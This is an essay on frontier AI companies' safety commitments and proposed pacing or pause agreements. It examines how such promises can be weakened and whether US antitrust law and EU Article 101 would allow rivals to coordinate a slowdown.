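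Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is useful to rivals only if it holds when pausing would hurt the developer that made it, and Anthropic removed its pledge as competition intensified.

Anthropic's condition would also seldom be met, because the leading American developers are so close together. Yet the company postponed pretraining in the autumn without claiming a significant lead. This suggests that its managers were willing to do more than the policy required, which is encouraging, but a rival could not have relied on that in advance.

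### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so this clause may be changed or removed.

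There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous capability is already freely available from one company, strict safeguards at another may inconvenience customers without preventing much harm. A conditional promise can also deter cheating, because rivals can expect any advantage they gain to be brief. The repeated-game model depends on conditional promises of this sort.

In that model, however, all the companies respond to the same signal. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it gains commercially if it decides they are not. Standards could also drift down. Suppose three developers each block 95% of attempts to misuse their models, and one of them cuts this to 80%. The others could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the first. The first developer would then be close to the industry norm, and none of the three would have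 much reason to return to 95%.

The companies could reduce this danger by agreeing that only a published finding from a shared reviewer can trigger the clause. They could also limit the adjustment to the capability in question and make it expire after three months unless the reviewer renews it. Then a careless release by xAI would not give OpenAI a permanent excuse to relax its own safeguards.

### Making promises harder to rewrite

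FATF's rules partly address redrafting. FATF (2024) specifies that assessors use the standards in force on a fixed date, and no country can change those standards by itself. If a country later repeals an important law, FATF treats this as a possible loss of compliance and can demand a new report. AI companies, by contrast, can currently drop an important commitment and receive credit for following the ones that remain.

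A notice period would be the simplest improvement. Under California's SB 53, a developer can publish a change to its safety framework after the change has taken effect. A pacing agreement could instead require 90 days' warning before a company loosens a promise, though a company should be able to tighten one immediately. The agreement could also apply the old wording to any model already in training, so that managers could not lower a standard because their newest model was about to fail it.

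Companies should also log each change to a definition. A useful entry would include the old and new wording, the reason, the people who approved it, the models it affected, and whether any model was close to the old limit at the time. One loosened definition may be a sensible correction, but if the log showed that a company had loosened six in a year, each shortly before a launch, rivals could reasonably suspect that it was changing them to allow the launches.

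Outside approval of changes to a promise would be stronger but harder to arrange. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. This adds some distance from management, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. Rivals would be poor judges too, since they could gain by refusing a sensible change. A standards body with independent staff, or an evaluator the company does not pay, would be more credible. The approver would need a deadline, and the old promise should stay in force if the deadline passes without a decision. Because this would keep bad rules in place longer, the approver should be able to grant short exceptions when a rule clearly isn't working.

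A company that could not get approval might leave a voluntary agreement, so the same notice period should apply to leaving. In the two-company example, a developer that races secretly for a quarter earns 5, because its rival is still holding back. If the developer had to announce its departure a quarter in advance, its rival could start racing on the same day it did, and the developer would earn only 1.

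## Does competition law allow rivals to monitor a slowdown?

Competition (antitrust) law is strict about agreements between rivals to produce less, and the checks that make such an agreement work can also help prove that it exists. For example, a developer that had to give three months' notice before leaving a pacing agreement would be telling its competitors when it planned to speed up. In an industry such as cement, prosecutors would probably treat that notice as evidence of a cartel.

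### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But some agreements, such as agreements to fix prices, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts will not consider any justification for them.

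The choice of test often decides the case. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for automatic violations, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Customers can sue for three times their loss. Suppose an unlawful slowdown deprived 10 million subscribers of improvements worth $5 a month for six months. They would have lost $300 million, the companies would owe $900 million, and the subscribers could collect the full amount from any one company.

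Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a coordinated pause risks being automatically illegal. Courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output this way, and a pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A milder pacing agreement would let companies release new models but limit how much better they could be.

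Officials treat slower innovation as a harm in its own right. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In a 2025 speech on AI, Gail Slater, then head of the department's Antitrust Division, called innovation a core element of competition (Slater, in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*).

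An agreement to slow down might not be automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit because college sports cannot exist unless the teams agree on some things, though it still found the limit illegal. Developers would struggle to use that argument, since they already sell AI models without any agreement on pace. The wording of an agreement may help a little. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to see a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

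### When competition itself is the danger

Developers would want to argue in court that racing is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

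The Court did not decide whether that was true. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that even under the rule of reason a company cannot argue that competition itself is unreasonable. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

AI developers could point out that the disasters they fear would harm far more people than a collapsed bridge. Felstead thinks this might make a court more charitable, but that a company's lawyers would still hesitate to risk years of litigation. But as I read the precedent, the size of the danger matters less than who decides what to do about it, and the Court left that decision to Congress.

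Courts are much more willing to allow safety standards. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court found nothing unlawful in a trade group's delay in certifying a new type of oil-well rod, because buyers remained free to buy rods without its approval. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel company antitrust immunity. It said safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures prevent interested members from biasing the result.

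SAFA, the standards body that three developers are planning, could therefore probably define a sound containment test and publish the results. Its legal position would be weaker if its members agreed not to release a model that failed, and weaker still if they agreed on how many models to release each year.

### How monitoring adds to the risk

Exchanging information can be illegal even when companies do not formally agree to limit anything. In the 1921 case *American Column & Lumber*, 365 hardwood producers sent their association detailed reports on sales, production and stocks, and met regularly to discuss the market. The association's manager warned them against overproduction, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court allowed another association, which did not discuss future prices, to circulate average costs and past sales, partly because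 the association made the statistics public and did not identify individual sellers' customers or transactions.

Critics liken pacing to such cases. The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to the publication of railway rates, which it says helped railway cartels catch members who secretly gave discounts. The comparison is unfair to evaluators who check only whether a company follows its own safety rules, but fairer to those who check whether every company is holding back.

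Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective but also help to prove that an agreement exists. This is a problem for anyone designing a pacing agreement, because stronger monitoring may make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

### Three possible arrangements

#### Identical promises made separately

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announce a 14-day waiting period. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so companies may lawfully copy one another if each decides for itself. But courts can infer an agreement from conduct, especially when a promise would make little sense for a company unless its rivals followed, and a promise to slow down looks very much like that kind of promise.

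The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that on 18 September four users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in San Francisco over an alleged agreement to slow down. The users argue that Amodei's September essay was an offer and that his competitors accepted it in public messages the same day. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they also claim a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

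The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which film distributors all received the same letter from a cinema chain, knew that the others had received it, and acted as it proposed. The Supreme Court found that this was enough to establish a conspiracy. However, companies can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing to slow down themselves, and the September messages set no rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress was accelerating could also help the company's defence, although it is embarrassing for Amodei's campaign.

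Conditional promises are riskier under competition law than unconditional ones. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A rival that replied "so would we" would come close to making an agreement. Anthropic's existing 14-day wait, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's reply.

#### A common evaluator that reports pass or fail

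The companies could instead promise one another to meet a standard, and let one evaluator publish only whether each had passed. This would keep training plans and test scores from rivals while giving the companies the shared signal they need to cooperate.

Lawyers call an arrangement in which competitors coordinate through a middleman "hub-and-spoke". Mondaq's *Agentic AI* explains that the spokes are the separate contracts with the middleman, and the rim is an agreement among the competitors. Without a rim, there is traditionally no conspiracy among the competitors. There might be no rim if each developer hired METR separately and decided alone how to respond to its verdicts. But a joint promise to slow down is an agreement among the competitors, however little the evaluator reports.

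The content of the promise would then matter most. Certifying that a company's monitoring system caught simulated attacks resembles product-safety certification, whereas certifying that the company did not improve its models too quickly means certifying that it restricted output. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor more defensible than a formal pact, but warns that if the contracts required every company to pause when one failed a test, that failure would still hold back the other companies' products.

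The evaluator should also keep each company's data separate. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent US appeals court rulings on pricing software, in which the claims depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. METR's separation of its Anthropic team from its other researchers helps do this.

#### Shared training schedules

Rivals would learn most about one another's pace by exchanging start dates, planned compute and release dates, but this would also carry the most legal risk. The information is secret, concerns future plans and identifies each company, and only about five developers would be sharing it. The schedules would help to prove any agreement to slow down. Even without such an agreement, a court could find that the exchange itself reduced competition, because a company that knows its rival won't release anything until June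 has less reason to hurry.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) sensibly proposes letting companies share technical signs of attacks and vulnerabilities, but not their roadmaps, cost estimates or release schedules. An evaluator or public agency could still see the schedules, as long as it did not pass them on.

### Legal ways through

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their joint research are also liable only for actual damages, rather than triple damages. But Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, through a process that is transparent, temporary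 and open to review.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Its answer, called a business review letter, would be useful for an arrangement such as a common evaluator. In 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, so a quick reply is possible. But the letter would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department can change its position.

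General guidance would help more companies at once, but the existing guidance has gaps. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyberthreat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement may not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had published nothing by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

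Congress could go further and exempt certain agreements altogether. A 2015 law exempted the sharing of information about cyberthreats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it had not become law by the autumn.

If the government imposed a binding limit by statute, the companies would not need to agree on anything, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. They could also lobby for the limit together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. Informal encouragement protects companies much less. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued unsuccessfully that officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices. The White House Accord has the same weakness because, as the Legal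 500 points out, the government invited the companies to regulate themselves but gave them no immunity.

| Route | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? | Could customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research Act | Not unless Congress amends it | Yes, usually for their actual loss |
| Justice Department review letter | Yes, if the department accepts the plan | Yes, for three times their loss |
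| Statutory exemption | Yes, if Congress writes it that way | Not over conduct the exemption covers |
| Limit imposed by law | No agreement is needed | Not merely because companies obeyed it |

### The response to Amodei's request

It is unclear how much Amodei was asking for when he sought the government's help with coordination in September. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his request for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026) describes it as a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In law, asking for permission to discuss hacking techniques is very different from asking for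 permission to agree to limit the pace of development.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on 15 September that, in his personal view, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing antitrust at the Justice Department, was more welcoming. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, but said that none had asked. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering whether to extend the cybersecurity guidance to AI.

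OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Two former officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, also rejected the case for an exemption. They are probably right about safety discussions, but an agreed slowdown could still be unlawful. Kanter distinguished legitimate safety work from cartel-like conduct.

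In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or review letters. One doubted that officials could weigh safety against lost competition after the *Professional Engineers* ruling. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts replied, so these views are only a rough guide to professional opinion.

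The government does not appear to have granted a waiver or issued guidance on pacing by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and mentions limits on production and technical development. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown reports that a senior Commission official confirmed in March that exchanging information can be enough. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

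The closest precedent concerns diesel cars. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do better. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' work on a common nozzle for the cleaning fluid or on the fluid's quality, which suggests that it too would treat a technical standard more leniently than a limit on performance.

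Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. European officials value joint research, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2023 regulation stating that such research can bring better products to market sooner. A slowdown would delay new products, so the companies would have to prove that safety gains counted as progress and that a less restrictive agreement would not achieve the same gains.

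The Commission does not seem to have taken a public position on pacing agreements or Amodei's request. Companies could ask it for informal guidance. They could also avoid the competition law problem if European law required the limits.

### The cartel objection

An agreed slowdown could make the leading AI companies richer even if AI were perfectly safe, which is a stronger argument for critics than the claim that AI executives are insincere. Il Foglio points out that a model loses value as soon as a competitor releases a better one. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until then. If the better model comes out after four months, the developer makes a profit of $1 billion. If an agreement delays it to six months, the profit triples to $3 billion. The companies' enthusiasm for pacing is therefore weak evidence that it is necessary.

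Customers might never notice what they had lost, because they would not know about models that were never built. Il Foglio compares the proposal to the Phoebus cartel of the 1920s, in which the leading light-bulb makers agreed to limit a bulb's life to 1,000 hours and presented this as standardisation.

Smaller companies could suffer most. Established developers can pay for audits, evaluators and lawyers out of large revenues, while an entrant must pay before it has many customers. Incumbents that write a safety test can also design it to suit their own methods. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are an obvious target because they compete on price. David Sacks, quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, says that a start-up that adapted an open model might take on the full burden of regulation under the compute threshold Anthropic's lobbyists want. Aidan Gomez,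 co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

Supporters of pacing can accept much of this. Congress or a public agency could set the limits so that rivals would not have to negotiate them. The limits could also apply only to the largest developers. As OhmyNews notes, a threshold of about 10^27 FLOP would still cover the leading models but spare most start-ups.

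Limits of this kind would favour entrants. Suppose a small developer is six months behind the leader and works at the same speed. If only the leader must wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, the gap falls to about three months after one generation and disappears after two. A cartel would be unlikely to adopt limits that helped its rivals catch up. But the limits would also create a safety problem, because the small developer could reach the frontier without the leader's safeguards. They would therefore have to start applying to a company as it caught up, whether its models were open or closed.

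Having a public body do the monitoring would not satisfy everyone, since Sacks calls even Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". Anthropic could make its case more convincing by asking for a threshold that clearly excludes small competitors.
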